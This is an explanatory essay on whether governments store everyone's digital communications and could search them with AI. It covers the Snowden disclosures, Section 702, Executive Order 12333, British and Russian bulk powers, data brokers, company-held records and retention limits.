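# Government storage of digital communications and AI search of the stored records

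## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many people believe that everything they send digitally, including emails, text messages, phone calls and web searches, is stored permanently, and that a government may one day use artificial intelligence (AI) to search all of it. Most of this belief is older than today's AI. In May 2013 Tim Clemente, a former counterterrorism agent of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), discussed on CNN the phone calls between Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a suspect in the Boston bombing, and his wife. The FBI is the main investigative agency of the US Department of Justice and also gathers intelligence about threats to the country. Clemente said that "all of that stuff is being captured as we speak", according to HuffPost's *Former FBI Counterterrorism Agent Tim Clemente* (2013), and a day later he added that "no digital communication is secure".

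The columnist Glenn Greenwald believed Clemente. In *Are all telephone calls recorded and accessible to the US government*, he read the remarks to mean that the government automatically records and stores every call, email and online chat. The FBI would not comment, but it pointed HuffPost to 2011 testimony about a law that requires phone companies to build their networks so that the government can intercept calls when it has lawful authority. Being able to tap a call on request is much more limited than having already recorded it, and the testimony did not settle which of the two Clemente meant.

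William Binney, a former National Security Agency (NSA) official who had become a critic of the agency, thought Greenwald's reading went too far. The NSA, part of the Department of War, collects and analyses foreign communications and other electronic signals for the US government. According to its *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview*, this mission covers only international terrorists and foreign powers, organisations or persons. In an interview quoted in the Daily Torch's *So how deep does the National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance program*, a post on a partisan blog, Binney said that people in the United States made about 3 billion calls a day. He did not think the agency recorded them all. He thought it worked from a list of targets.

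The everyday version of the claim has kept circulating, and it often doesn't specify who stores the records. In *Prompted by the Jones case*, a poster on the Straight Dope message board asked whether everything anyone does by phone or computer is "really saved somewhere", after hearing about the messages found on the broadcaster Alex Jones's phone. Those messages were stored on a phone, not in a government database. In 2026, a sentence saying that the FBI can get everything a person types into a chatbot went viral. An essay in Common Dreams called that too broad and suggested that the truth "may be narrower, and worse".

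### The argument in four steps

Stated with more care, the belief becomes an argument:

1. Governments collect communications on a large scale.
2. They keep what they collect.
3. AI makes it cheap to search what they keep.
4. Rules will not reliably prevent such searches, or a later government can change the rules.

So people should act as if a government stores everything they send and can search it.

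The conclusion is a rule of conduct, which could be sensible even if the plain factual belief is false. Someone who cannot tell which of her messages a government holds may reasonably treat them all as stored, much as a driver who cannot see the speed cameras keeps to the limit everywhere. Binney's objection about volume therefore counts heavily against Greenwald's reading but much less against the argument.

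The steps are also weaker claims than they seem. "On a large scale" can mean billions of records that are still a small share of all traffic. Step 2 requires only that a record be kept until somebody wants it, not that it be kept permanently. Step 3 does not apply to messages that nobody collected or that an agency has already deleted. Step 4 is a forecast about what legislatures, courts and officials will do, so technical evidence alone cannot settle it.

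### The Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden made nearly all of this argument, without the AI, in an interview that *The Guardian* published on 9 June 2013. Snowden, then 29, worked at the NSA's office in Hawaii as an employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and had given journalists a large set of secret documents. In the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *You're Being Watched* (2013), he says that the NSA takes in everyone's communications by default because that is the easiest way to get at its targets. He says that storage grows every year "by orders of magnitude", so an official who comes to suspect someone, even wrongly, can go back and examine that person's whole past. In his view, only policy restrains the system, and a new leader could "flip the switch", resulting in what he called "turnkey tyranny". Unlike many who have repeated his argument, he said only that the NSA stores communications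 "for periods of time", not permanently.

The stories had begun four days earlier, on 5 June, when *The Guardian* published a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). The order required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of all calls in its systems, every day for three months. The records included numbers, times and durations, but not what the callers said. This is an example of bulk collection, which means gathering data without naming a specific target. Congress created the FISC in 1978, and its eleven federal district judges rule on government requests to carry out surveillance for foreign intelligence. The government is the only party in almost all the court's proceedings, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, an explainer from the US intelligence agencies. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Guardian US* (2014) reprints the stories and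 the citation for the public service medal they won.

On 6 June the newspaper reported on a 41-slide presentation about PRISM, a programme for obtaining emails, chats and files from nine large internet companies. The slides describe collection "directly from the servers" of the companies, but those that responded to the newspaper denied knowing of any such programme. Leaked slides are good evidence of how an agency described its work to its staff, but weaker evidence of how the system worked.

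Much of the public record comes from this one leak because official channels released so little. The order barred Verizon from revealing its existence. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned for about two years that Americans would be "stunned" by the government's reading of the law, but secrecy rules kept them from naming the programmes. Journalists had found pieces of the story before, and *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the NSA was gathering the call records of tens of millions of Americans, but the leaked documents let outsiders check such reports.

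The Snowden documents have gaps. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who worked through many of them, recalls in *Snowden Ten Years Later* (2023) that they gave detailed accounts of what the NSA had found and how, but almost never included the most sensitive facts, such as which company a code name referred to. The documents also stop in 2013. For later years, the record consists mainly of what the government has chosen or been obliged to publish, including yearly statistics and declassified court opinions.

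### Surveillance and spying

The AI step also draws heavily on Schneier. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (December 2023), he asked readers to imagine hiring a private detective. A detective told to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one told to spy on the person plants a bug and reports what they said.

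Phones, card payments and apps made surveillance in this sense cheap, because they produce the records as a by-product. Spying stayed expensive because, although a government could easily tap a phone, somebody still had to listen to the recording and make sense of it. Schneier argues that this need for human labour kept spying from becoming a mass activity.

Schneier thinks language models remove that limit. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can read, summarise, translate and answer questions about new text. It can search stored transcripts or emails by meaning, whereas older software needed the exact word. For example, someone might ask who has talked about a particular topic in the past month, or whether anybody told person A to do what A then did. Schneier concedes that the tools miss things and make mistakes, but replies that people do too,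 and that a human listener, unlike software, can't be copied a million times.

Schneier's claim about storage softened between versions. In the 2023 essay he wrote that "all the data will be saved". The journal version, *AI and Spying*, posted in January 2026, drops that sentence. *AI and Spying* says that the data "can all be saved" and predicts that AI will make "vast troves of previously unprocessable data" searchable. The later wording is more defensible, since neither version offers evidence that any government keeps the content of ordinary conversations in general. Schneier makes a case for step 3 but assumes much of step 2.

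Easier analysis also matters for the records that Schneier classes as surveillance. Yank-Jacobs (2026), writing about that year's dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, cites a report in *The Atlantic* that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude on data that could include Americans' movements, card transactions and search queries. Of these, only search queries come close to what a hidden microphone would pick up.

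### Content and metadata

Schneier's distinction resembles the one surveillance law has long made between content and metadata. Content is what people write in a message or say in a call. Metadata is data about the communication, such as who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where.

| | Content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The subject line and the body | The sender's and recipient's addresses |
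| Phone call | The words the callers speak | The two numbers and the length of the call |
| Web lookup | The search words the user types | The name of the site and the time of the connection |

"Communications data" is the British legal term for metadata. The UK government's *Communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025) sums it up as the "who", "when", "where" and "how" of a communication. The code treats an email's subject line as content because it conveys meaning, even though it sits among the headers.

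Web addresses are hard to classify because a single address can contain both traffic data and content. *Chapter 6* of an older British report on surveillance powers uses a Google search as an example. Everything up to the first slash, which directs the request to Google, is traffic data. Everything after it, including the search words, is content.

A second complication is that people can often guess the content from the metadata. If a record shows that someone rang a cancer clinic three times in a week, most readers would guess the subject, even though the record contains none of the conversation. Under the British code, meaning that a reader infers from the fact of a communication does not turn the record into content. Such inferences can also be wrong. The code notes that internet connection records can include connections that a phone or browser makes by itself, so an entry does not prove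 that the owner did anything.

US law defines "contents" in two ways. The Department of Justice's *1049. Definition—"Contents"*, an archived note for prosecutors, explains that for criminal wiretaps the word means the substance or meaning of a communication and excludes the identity of the parties. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that created the FISC, it also covers the parties' identities and the fact that they communicated, according to the Department of Justice's *1077. Electronic Surveillance*. An official who denies collecting "contents" may therefore be denying the collection of all this information or only of what was communicated. Here the word has the narrower sense.

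### One email, four stages

Suppose a woman in Ohio emails a supplier in Istanbul. Four things could happen to the email, and most confusion about government surveillance comes from treating them as the same thing.

An agency could collect the woman's email. The best-documented route is Section 702 of FISA, under which US agencies make American providers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each. If the NSA has listed the supplier's address as a selector, meaning an identifier it uses to collect communications, it gets her email as well. This is called incidental collection, because she wrote to a target but is not one herself. The intelligence agencies counted 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If neither the supplier nor anyone else on the message is a target, Section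 702 does not cover the email, though other powers might.

The agency could then keep the record until its retention period ends, when it must delete it. The woman's and the supplier's email providers also have copies. The first two stages can therefore happen in reverse order, with a company keeping a record for years before any government asks for it. For that reason, "archive" here means any store of communications that a government holds or can obtain. A company cannot hand over records it never kept. When a US grand jury demanded data from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal produced only the time someone had created the account and the date it last connected.

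Next, someone could search the archive. An FBI employee might type in the woman's address and get back whatever the Section 702 databases hold under it. In US surveillance law this is a query, and the FBI needs no warrant for it. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Those figures cover only this third stage, so they don't show how many Americans' emails are in the databases but have never been searched for.

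Finally, a person could read it. An email can pass through the first three stages without any human being having seen a word.

Agencies separate the stages when they describe their own powers. The NSA writes that it "collects, retains, analyzes, and disseminates" intelligence, which adds the stage of passing information on. The *Bulk acquisition of communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025) treats obtaining data under British bulk warrants and selecting some of it for examination as distinct acts. In public argument the stages tend to merge, so people can take "the government collects your email" to mean that an agent reads it, or "nobody is reading your email" to mean that nobody has it.

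The word "collect" has caused the worst confusion. In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and he said no. After the Verizon order became public, Clapper defended his answer by citing a 1982 Defense Department manual under which data counts as collected only once a human analyst reads it, according to a 2026 essay on the blog emptysqua.re. By that definition, collection, the first stage, does not happen until an analyst reads the data in the fourth. The essay also raises the question of where a language model fits, since it can read the woman's email, summarise it and draw conclusions about her before any analyst opens the file.

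Rules also apply to particular stages, which affects how far step 4 can be trusted. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the FISC approved a one-year certification in March and the law allows collection until that expires. Congress is now debating whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications. A warrant requirement would restrict the third stage but not the first two. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in a piece republished by Techdirt that the FBI can query and read Americans' side of these exchanges without a warrant.

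People alarmed by steps 1 to 3 disagree about step 4. The blogger at emptysqua.re has "no faith that the law will protect our private data" and puts his hope in electing trustworthy people. The campaign group EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* gives a similar warning about AI and stored data but backs two bills to restrict searches, which makes sense only if agencies can be held to rules. Schneier writes that governments could prohibit mass spying but doubts that they will, given how little they have done about mass surveillance. Even a strict warrant rule would protect only one party to the Ohio email. The supplier in Istanbul is not a US person (mainly citizens and permanent residents), so the agencies could still search for his messages without a warrant.

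## What governments are known to collect

Arguments about how much governments collect often depend on when collection is considered to begin. A well-known example is James Clapper's answer to Senator Ron Wyden on 12 March 2013, nearly three months before the Verizon order became public. When Wyden asked whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, Clapper said "No sir" and then "Not wittingly", according to Vermont Public's *Clapper Apologizes For Answer On NSA's Data Collection* (2013).

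### Three meanings of "collect"

In June 2013 Clapper told Andrea Mitchell of NBC News that he had given his answer in the "least most untruthful manner", according to a transcript from his office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). He compared the world's communications to a huge library. To him, collecting Americans' data meant taking a book off the shelf, opening it and reading it, so he did not count storing phone numbers and call times as collection.

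On 21 June, Clapper (2013) withdrew the answer in a letter to the chair of the Senate intelligence committee, calling it "clearly erroneous". He said that he had been thinking about the content of communications and "simply didn't think of" the phone-records programme. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* that he could not have misled the committee's members, so he deceived the public instead.

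The essay on emptysqua.re traces Clapper's defence to a 1982 Pentagon manual, *DoD 5240.1-R*. He mentioned no manual in the interview or the letter, and the manual's test differs from his. Under the manual, information counted as "collected" once an employee of a Pentagon intelligence agency had received it for use in official duties. Electronic data counted only after processing "into intelligible form". The wording does not require a person to have read the information.

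The rule was still open to wide interpretation. The Intercept (2014) quoted a Defense Intelligence Agency handbook that told staff to think of collection as "gathering, plus", where the "plus" was some act showing an intention to use or keep the information. Staff could hold material for up to six months while a supervisor decided whether they were allowed to collect it, and the material did not count as collected during that time. According to a footnote, the meaning of "intelligible form" could be "somewhat problematic".

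The Pentagon replaced this definition in a new manual in 2016. Under the manual, collection occurs "upon receipt", according to the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016), so the rules protecting Americans apply as soon as the data arrives. The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) adopts the manual as the agency's own rules. The manual does not count information as collected if it only passes momentarily through an agency's computers, an exception that matters for internet cables.

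An official could truthfully say "we do not collect data on millions of Americans" under some definitions of "collect" but not others. The table applies each definition to two kinds of data an agency might hold.

| Meaning of "collect" | Call records of millions of Americans | Raw recordings of millions of Americans that nobody has processed |
|---|---|---|
| Clapper's library: someone opens the content and reads it | True | True |
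| 1982 manual: an employee receives it for use, in intelligible form | Hard to defend, because phone companies supplied readable records that the NSA meant to use | True until processing |
| 2016 manual: the agency receives it | False | False |

The 2016 meaning is closest to ordinary English, and "collect" has that meaning here.

### Section 702: providers and cables

The government has confirmed how Section 702 works. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send documents called certifications to the FISC, describing the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. Four are in force, covering foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The court reviews these categories and the accompanying rules but does not approve individual targets.

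Analysts choose the targets. Each target must be a foreigner whom the analyst reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have, send or receive information in one of the categories. The analyst records the reasons and "tasks" the person's selectors, which are identifiers such as an email address or phone number, for collection. Collection then takes one of two routes.

On the first route, the government sends the selector to a US company with an order to help, and the company hands over the messages to and from that account. Officials now call this downstream collection, and it appears as PRISM in the Snowden slides. Fortune (2023) gives Google as an example of a company that must comply.

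The second route, upstream collection, relies on the companies that operate the internet's main cables and switches. Filters are designed to discard purely domestic traffic. They compare the rest with the list of selectors, and the NSA receives any matches. It can also collect phone calls this way. The leaked documents name two upstream programmes, FAIRVIEW and STORMBREW.

Until 2017 the NSA also collected messages that merely mentioned a target's selector, even if neither the sender nor the recipient was a target. Congress banned the practice in 2024, and *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) states that the NSA has not resumed it. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, wrote the report. The board lacked a quorum and did not vote on it.

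The same 2024 law widened the group of companies that must help. It can now include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The government told the PCLOB that it has used the wider definition only in a limited way, but the extent of that use is classified.

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives a count of 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. The first published figure, for 2013, was 89,138. A target can be a person, a group or a foreign power, and one target may use several selectors, so the count does not equal the number of people or accounts. The FBI can see the raw messages of about 3% of the targets, or roughly 10,600. By comparison, the parts of FISA that require an individual court order covered 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were US persons.

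The number of messages collected is much less certain. In an October 2011 opinion, later declassified, the FISC put it at more than 250 million internet communications a year, about nine-tenths of them from providers. No newer total is public. If the volume had grown in proportion to the number of targets since 2013, it would now be close to a billion a year, but nobody outside the agencies knows whether the average target still produces as many messages.

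Officials say Section 702 surveillance is not bulk collection, because an analyst has to pick every target. The PCLOB reached the same conclusion in 2014 and 2023. Its 2026 staff report adds that when an American writes to a target, the agencies get only the messages between those two. The report also repeats an earlier unanimous finding that Section 702 would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent". The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, objects that upstream filtering scans nearly all the internet communications that enter or leave the United States. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since traffic that passes through a filter and moves on has not been collected in the 2016 sense, even though a machine has examined it. "Nearly all" is the Brennan Center's estimate, and the government has published no figure to compare it with.

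### How many Americans Section 702 takes in

The main unknown in the public record is how many Americans have their communications collected under Section 702. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall first asked for the number in 2011. In 2012 the intelligence community's inspector general relayed the conclusion of the NSA's inspector general that the NSA office lacked the capacity to produce an estimate and that the review would itself violate Americans' privacy. Clapper later promised an estimate to members of Congress and civil liberties groups. His successor, Dan Coats, abandoned it in June 2017, telling senators that it "remains infeasible" to devise an exact and meaningful count (Fortune, 2017). Privacy experts quoted in the same article thought the number could be in the millions.

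There are two main reasons for the refusal. An email address does not show its owner's nationality, so measuring the intrusion on people's privacy would require analysts to investigate people they otherwise had no interest in, which is itself an intrusion. Coats also argued that reviewing even a small sample would take staff away from the NSA's main work. Lawfare, a national security law site, responded by asking what the review would cost.

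The first reason is serious, but it applies mainly to an exact count of US citizens and residents. In his office's press release *Wyden Suggests Ways to Estimate Americans Swept Up Under Foreign Surveillance Program*, Senator Wyden proposed counting people located in the United States instead. Location is easier to infer than citizenship, for example from a phone number's country code or an internet address. In 2022 the Princeton researchers Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer published a cryptographic method that would let agencies and companies compute a total without showing each other their lists of accounts.

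The NSA also did something similar for the 2011 FISC case. Its staff reviewed a random sample of 50,440 upstream items by hand, and the court estimated from the results that the agency might be taking in as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. That question was narrower, but the review shows that sampling is possible, so a rough estimate looks feasible even if the precise one that Coats rejected does not.

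In July 2014 *The Washington Post* reported on about 160,000 intercepted email and chat conversations that Snowden had leaked. Nine in ten account holders were not the intended targets. Nearly half the files contained names, addresses or other details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. The files were not a random sample, so these proportions can't be applied to the whole collection.

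A total "in the millions" is believable but unproven, because the number depends almost entirely on contact rates that only the agencies could measure. If one target in five exchanged messages with five Americans whom no other target contacted, the total would be about 350,000 people. If every target had ten such contacts, it would be 3.5 million.

### Executive Order 12333

The US collects most of its signals intelligence under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, rather than under Section 702. US agencies collect communications abroad from cables, satellites, hacked networks or foreign partners, under procedures that the attorney general approves. No court approves the collection, and the government publishes no count of targets.

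The 1981 order allows bulk collection. Executive Order 14086 of 2022 tells agencies to prefer targeted collection but lets them collect in bulk when they cannot get the information otherwise. It limits the use of bulk data to six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. In February 2022 Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich released a declassified letter revealing that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had run its own bulk programme under the 1981 order. The agency kept the type of data secret.

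Details of the NSA's programmes come from leaks. In May 2014, Ryan Devereaux, Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras used Snowden's documents to describe SOMALGET, which recorded the audio of nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept it for up to 30 days. The NSA seems to have gained access to the calls, apparently without the Bahamian government's knowledge, through equipment the country had accepted for lawful wiretaps on behalf of the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Analysts used the recordings to look for drug traffickers and people smugglers. The Bahamas had fewer than 400,000 residents but received several million American visitors a year, whose local calls would also have been recorded.

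SOMALGET is the clearest known case of an agency recording a whole country's calls. It also operated in a second country, which the journalists declined to name and WikiLeaks later identified as Afghanistan. Other leaked documents describe the programmes below. The figures come from internal NSA documents and are all more than ten years old.

| Programme | What the NSA took in | Scale in the leaked documents |
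|---|---|---|
| SOMALGET | Audio of mobile calls in two countries | Over 100 million call events a day |
| MUSCULAR, run with Britain | Data moving between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad | About 181 million records in 30 days |
| DISHFIRE | Text messages from around the world | Nearly 200 million a day |
| Phone-location collection | Positions of mobile phones worldwide | Nearly 5 billion records a day |

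MUSCULAR mattered for Americans in particular because a message between two people in Ohio could cross a foreign cable when Google copied it to another data centre. Collection from that cable fell under the 1981 order instead of FISA. Google and Yahoo then began encrypting those links, so a tap in the same place today would yield much less.

### The phone-records programme

The US government has confirmed, and since ended, its bulk collection of domestic phone records. From 2006 the FISC approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed orders for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that all call records were relevant because the records of unknown terrorists would be among them. Phone companies sent the NSA new records every day, as the Verizon order required. Analysts could start from a suspect's number and look up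 the numbers it had called, then the numbers those had called. At first they could also go one step further. If each person had 40 contacts, with no overlap, three steps would reach 64,000 people.

In February 2014 *The Washington Post* reported, citing officials, that the programme was collecting less than 30% of Americans' call records, mainly because the NSA had trouble adding mobile phone data. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. A month later Congress required the records to stay with the phone companies, and bulk collection ended that November. The NSA could still request records linked to particular numbers.

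Under that replacement, the NSA received more than 434 million call records from just 11 targets in 2018. The same year, it announced that it was deleting records because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive, and it soon stopped using the system. The legal power for it expired in March 2020.

The US government still has a narrower power to obtain orders for business records from firms such as airlines, hotels, storage companies and car-rental companies. Records from those orders contained 268,369 unique identifiers in 2025, up from 63,260 in 2024, according to ODNI. An identifier can be an email address or phone number, so these figures don't show how many people the orders affected.

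### Tempora and Britain's bulk powers

*The Guardian* revealed Tempora in June 2013, again from Snowden's documents. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had tapped fibre-optic cables where they came ashore in Britain. It stored content for three days and metadata for 30, while software filtered the traffic and analysts searched it. According to the documents, GCHQ had taps on more than 200 cables, could process data from at least 46 at a time and was handling 600 million "telephone events" a day.

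The British government has never confirmed the name or those figures, but it has confirmed the practice. Parliament's intelligence committee reported in 2015 that GCHQ intercepts communications in bulk, but only on a very small percentage of the links that make up the internet. Both descriptions can be true, because a few dozen cables may be a small share of the world's total and still carry the messages of a great many people.

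In November 2015 the home secretary, Theresa May, disclosed a second programme, which had collected metadata in bulk from phone companies in Britain under a vague clause in a 1984 telecommunications law. The US programme that collected domestic phone records in bulk ended the same month.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave these practices an explicit legal basis. Agencies may intercept content in bulk, acquire metadata in bulk from companies, hack equipment in bulk, and hold bulk personal datasets (large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest). Bulk interception must be aimed mainly at communications with at least one end outside the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). Bulk acquisition of metadata has no such limit. A minister issues each warrant and a senior judge reviews it. One warrant can cover a whole company's records, so the number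 of warrants gives little idea of how many people they affect.

### Russia and China

Russian law requires phone and internet companies to install equipment, known as SORM, that gives the Federal Security Service (FSB) direct access to their networks. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that the security services had the technical means to intercept any user's mobile calls without showing the operator a warrant. Another law, which took effect in 2018, requires operators to store the content of calls and messages for up to six months. How often the FSB uses its access and how fully operators comply are not public. Russia's law comes closer than any US or British law to matching the belief that governments store everything.

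China's laws in this area are broad, and its statistics are secret. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. In 2020 the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab showed experimentally that WeChat analysed documents and images sent between accounts registered outside China and used them to extend its censorship inside the country. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that it was part of a system that gathered personal details, including people's use of certain phone apps, and flagged people for investigation. These findings are strong evidence about WeChat and Xinjiang, but they do not establish that Beijing keeps a central store of everyone's messages.

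### Buying records from data brokers

Agencies can also buy records from data brokers, which package and sell data that phone apps and advertising networks gather on users. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not cover data anyone can buy.

U.S. officials have confirmed several government purchases of data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone-location data, some of it from phones in the United States, and that its staff had searched the U.S. data five times in two and a half years. In a December 2023 letter the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, wrote that the agency bought "netflow" data on domestic internet traffic but did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.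 The homeland security department's inspector general found in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service had bought phone-location data.

Wyden described the NSA's purchases as internet browsing records. Netflow data shows which internet address connected to which, when, and how much data they exchanged. It can reveal that someone used a particular website or app, but it doesn't contain the page they read or the words they typed.

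The total scale is unknown, perhaps even to the government. A panel advising the director of national intelligence reported in 2022 that commercial data covers nearly everyone and includes information that agencies could once get only by targeting a person. The panel recommended that the agencies catalogue the data they buy, because they did not know its full extent.

### What companies hold and must hand over

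Companies hold the largest collections of ordinary people's messages. Email providers, phone companies and search engines keep records to run their services and sell advertising, and governments can demand those records. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the general rules. Investigators usually need a warrant for content such as the text of an email, while a court order or subpoena is enough for many account details. The FBI can also obtain some basic records with a national security letter, which does not need a judge's approval and usually comes with a gag order. Large companies publish counts of the demands they receive.

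Most demands name an account, but some ask a company to find the people who match a description. After an arson attack killed five members of a family in Denver in 2020, police obtained a warrant for information on anyone who had searched Google for the address of the house in the days before the fire. Google's answer led detectives to three teenagers. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023. To answer such a warrant, a company has to search the histories of all its users, including millions of people who have no connection with the crime.

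Companies also store chatbot conversations, which can be more revealing than searches because people explain their circumstances at length. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for data on a ChatGPT user, whom investigators had linked to a child-abuse website. The suspect had described some prompts to an undercover agent, and investigators wanted to identify the person who had typed them. Private litigants can also obtain chat records. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed.

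The viral claim that the FBI can get everything a person types into a chatbot is therefore roughly right if investigators have identified the user and have a warrant, and the company still has the logs. None of these cases shows the government receiving a continuous copy of all chats. There is public evidence of such bulk transfers for American phone records before 2015, but not for searches or chatbot conversations.

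## How long collected records are kept

American and British agencies must delete most of what they collect but never use, in many cases within five years. They may indefinitely keep whatever they judge useful. Nobody outside the agencies knows how much they keep this way, because ODNI publishes yearly counts of targets and searches but not of messages kept past the usual limit.

### The published limits

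The table shows how long each body may hold material that nobody has judged useful. The figures for XKeyscore, Tempora and SOMALGET come from leaked documents more than ten years old, so these practices may have changed.

| Store | Limit |
|---|---|
| XKeyscore, the NSA's search system for raw internet traffic | Content 3 to 5 days, metadata 30 days |
| Tempora, GCHQ's cable taps | Content 3 days, metadata 30 days |
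| SOMALGET, the NSA's recordings of Bahamian calls | 30 days |
| Section 702 data at the NSA | 5 years after the yearly certification expires |
| Section 702 data at the FBI | 5 years after expiry if nobody has reviewed it, 15 years if somebody has |
| Americans' communications that US agencies collect without a court order | 5 years |
| Other unevaluated data at the CIA, under its 2017 rules | Up to 25 years |
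| Metadata that British companies must keep on a minister's orders | Up to 12 months |
| Communications that British agencies intercept | Normally up to 2 years |
| Russian phone companies | Content up to 6 months, metadata 3 years |

XKeyscore, Tempora and SOMALGET stored data in rolling buffers, where new data overwrote the oldest, because the agencies collected too much traffic to keep. According to an XKeyscore document that *The Guardian* published in July 2013, some sites took in more than 20 terabytes a day and could store it for as little as 24 hours. Analysts could copy anything interesting into longer-term databases such as Pinwale, which kept material for up to five years.

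For someone who was not already a target, the buffers Snowden disclosed would have given an analyst a few days of content and a month of metadata. This limits his warning that an official could go back over a person's whole past. Under its phone-records programme, the NSA could keep records for five years, but they did not include the content of calls.

Under the NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), the five years for Section 702 data run from the date the certification expires, not from the day the NSA collected the message. Minimisation procedures limit how an agency keeps, uses and shares information about US persons. The current certification runs until 17 March 2027, according to a Brennan Center calculation quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. If the NSA collects the Ohio woman's email to Istanbul today, it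 could therefore hold the email unread until March 2032.

That date is based on the assumption that the 2026 rules, which are still secret, resemble the earlier ones. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) described the 2025 rules as very similar to those of 2024. Section 702's lapse in June does not shorten the period. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the repealed law still governs orders in force when it ended.

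The FBI's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024) allow the FBI to keep a message longer if someone has reviewed it. The FBI must destroy an unreviewed message after five years. If someone has reviewed the message but not marked it as useful, staff have full access to it for ten years. For the next five years, a search shows them only that a match exists, and a senior official or that official's designee must approve opening the message. The FBI must then destroy it unless the FISC approves a longer period.

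In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's metadata for between six months and two years. Later rulings allowed general retention of traffic and location data only in narrow cases, chiefly for a limited time during a serious threat to national security. The court may now loosen these limits. In an opinion summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed allowing general retention for more purposes if companies kept the categories of data strictly separate, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a user's private life. He thought Belgium's 2022 law failed this test, partly because companies could in some circumstances extend the retention period themselves. His opinion does not bind the judges.

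Russia requires more storage than any of these Western systems, but even there the law asks for months of content and years of metadata.

Some companies keep records much longer than governments do. In September 2013, *The New York Times* described the Hemisphere Project, in which AT&T employees searched the company's call records for drug investigators who presented subpoenas. The records went back to 1987, and AT&T added about four billion a day. They covered any call that passed through an AT&T switch, including calls by other companies' customers. It is therefore close to true that American call metadata is kept permanently, although by a company. Email also lasts a long time because people don't delete it, and a provider keeps a mailbox for as long as its owner does.

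### What agencies may keep indefinitely

Four exceptions to the five-year limit account for most of what an American agency could keep for good.

- Intelligence value. The FBI's procedures set no time limit for anything that "reasonably appears to be" foreign intelligence, or that an analyst needs in order to understand it. The NSA must destroy raw data at five years "unless NSA specifically determines that each specific item" meets its standards for keeping.
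- A written extension. The head of the NSA's Operations Directorate can decide that it needs "a specific category of communications" for "a longer specified period". The agency must report the decision, and the FISC must hear of it promptly. At the FBI an assistant director or someone more senior can extend the life of unreviewed material, and must renew the extension every year.
- Evidence of a crime. Both agencies may keep information about a crime that "has been, is being, or is about to be committed". The NSA has to have passed it to law enforcement.
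- Lawsuits. The NSA may keep data that it has to preserve for "pending or anticipated" litigation, whether civil, criminal or administrative. The Justice Department must identify the data in writing, staff who are not working on the case normally lose access to it, and the NSA must destroy it promptly once the obligation ends.

A separate rule lets the NSA hold encrypted messages while it tries to break them.

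The intelligence-value exception matters most, because it has no end date and needs no senior approval. The standard is also low, since one trained employee can judge whether a message meets the "reasonably appears to be" test. The CIA has a similar category. Its Section 702 rules used to give examples of information that it may keep indefinitely, which were the public's best guide to what this power covered. The 2025 version dropped the examples without changing the power, and the government told the court that it would put suitable examples into internal policy documents and training.

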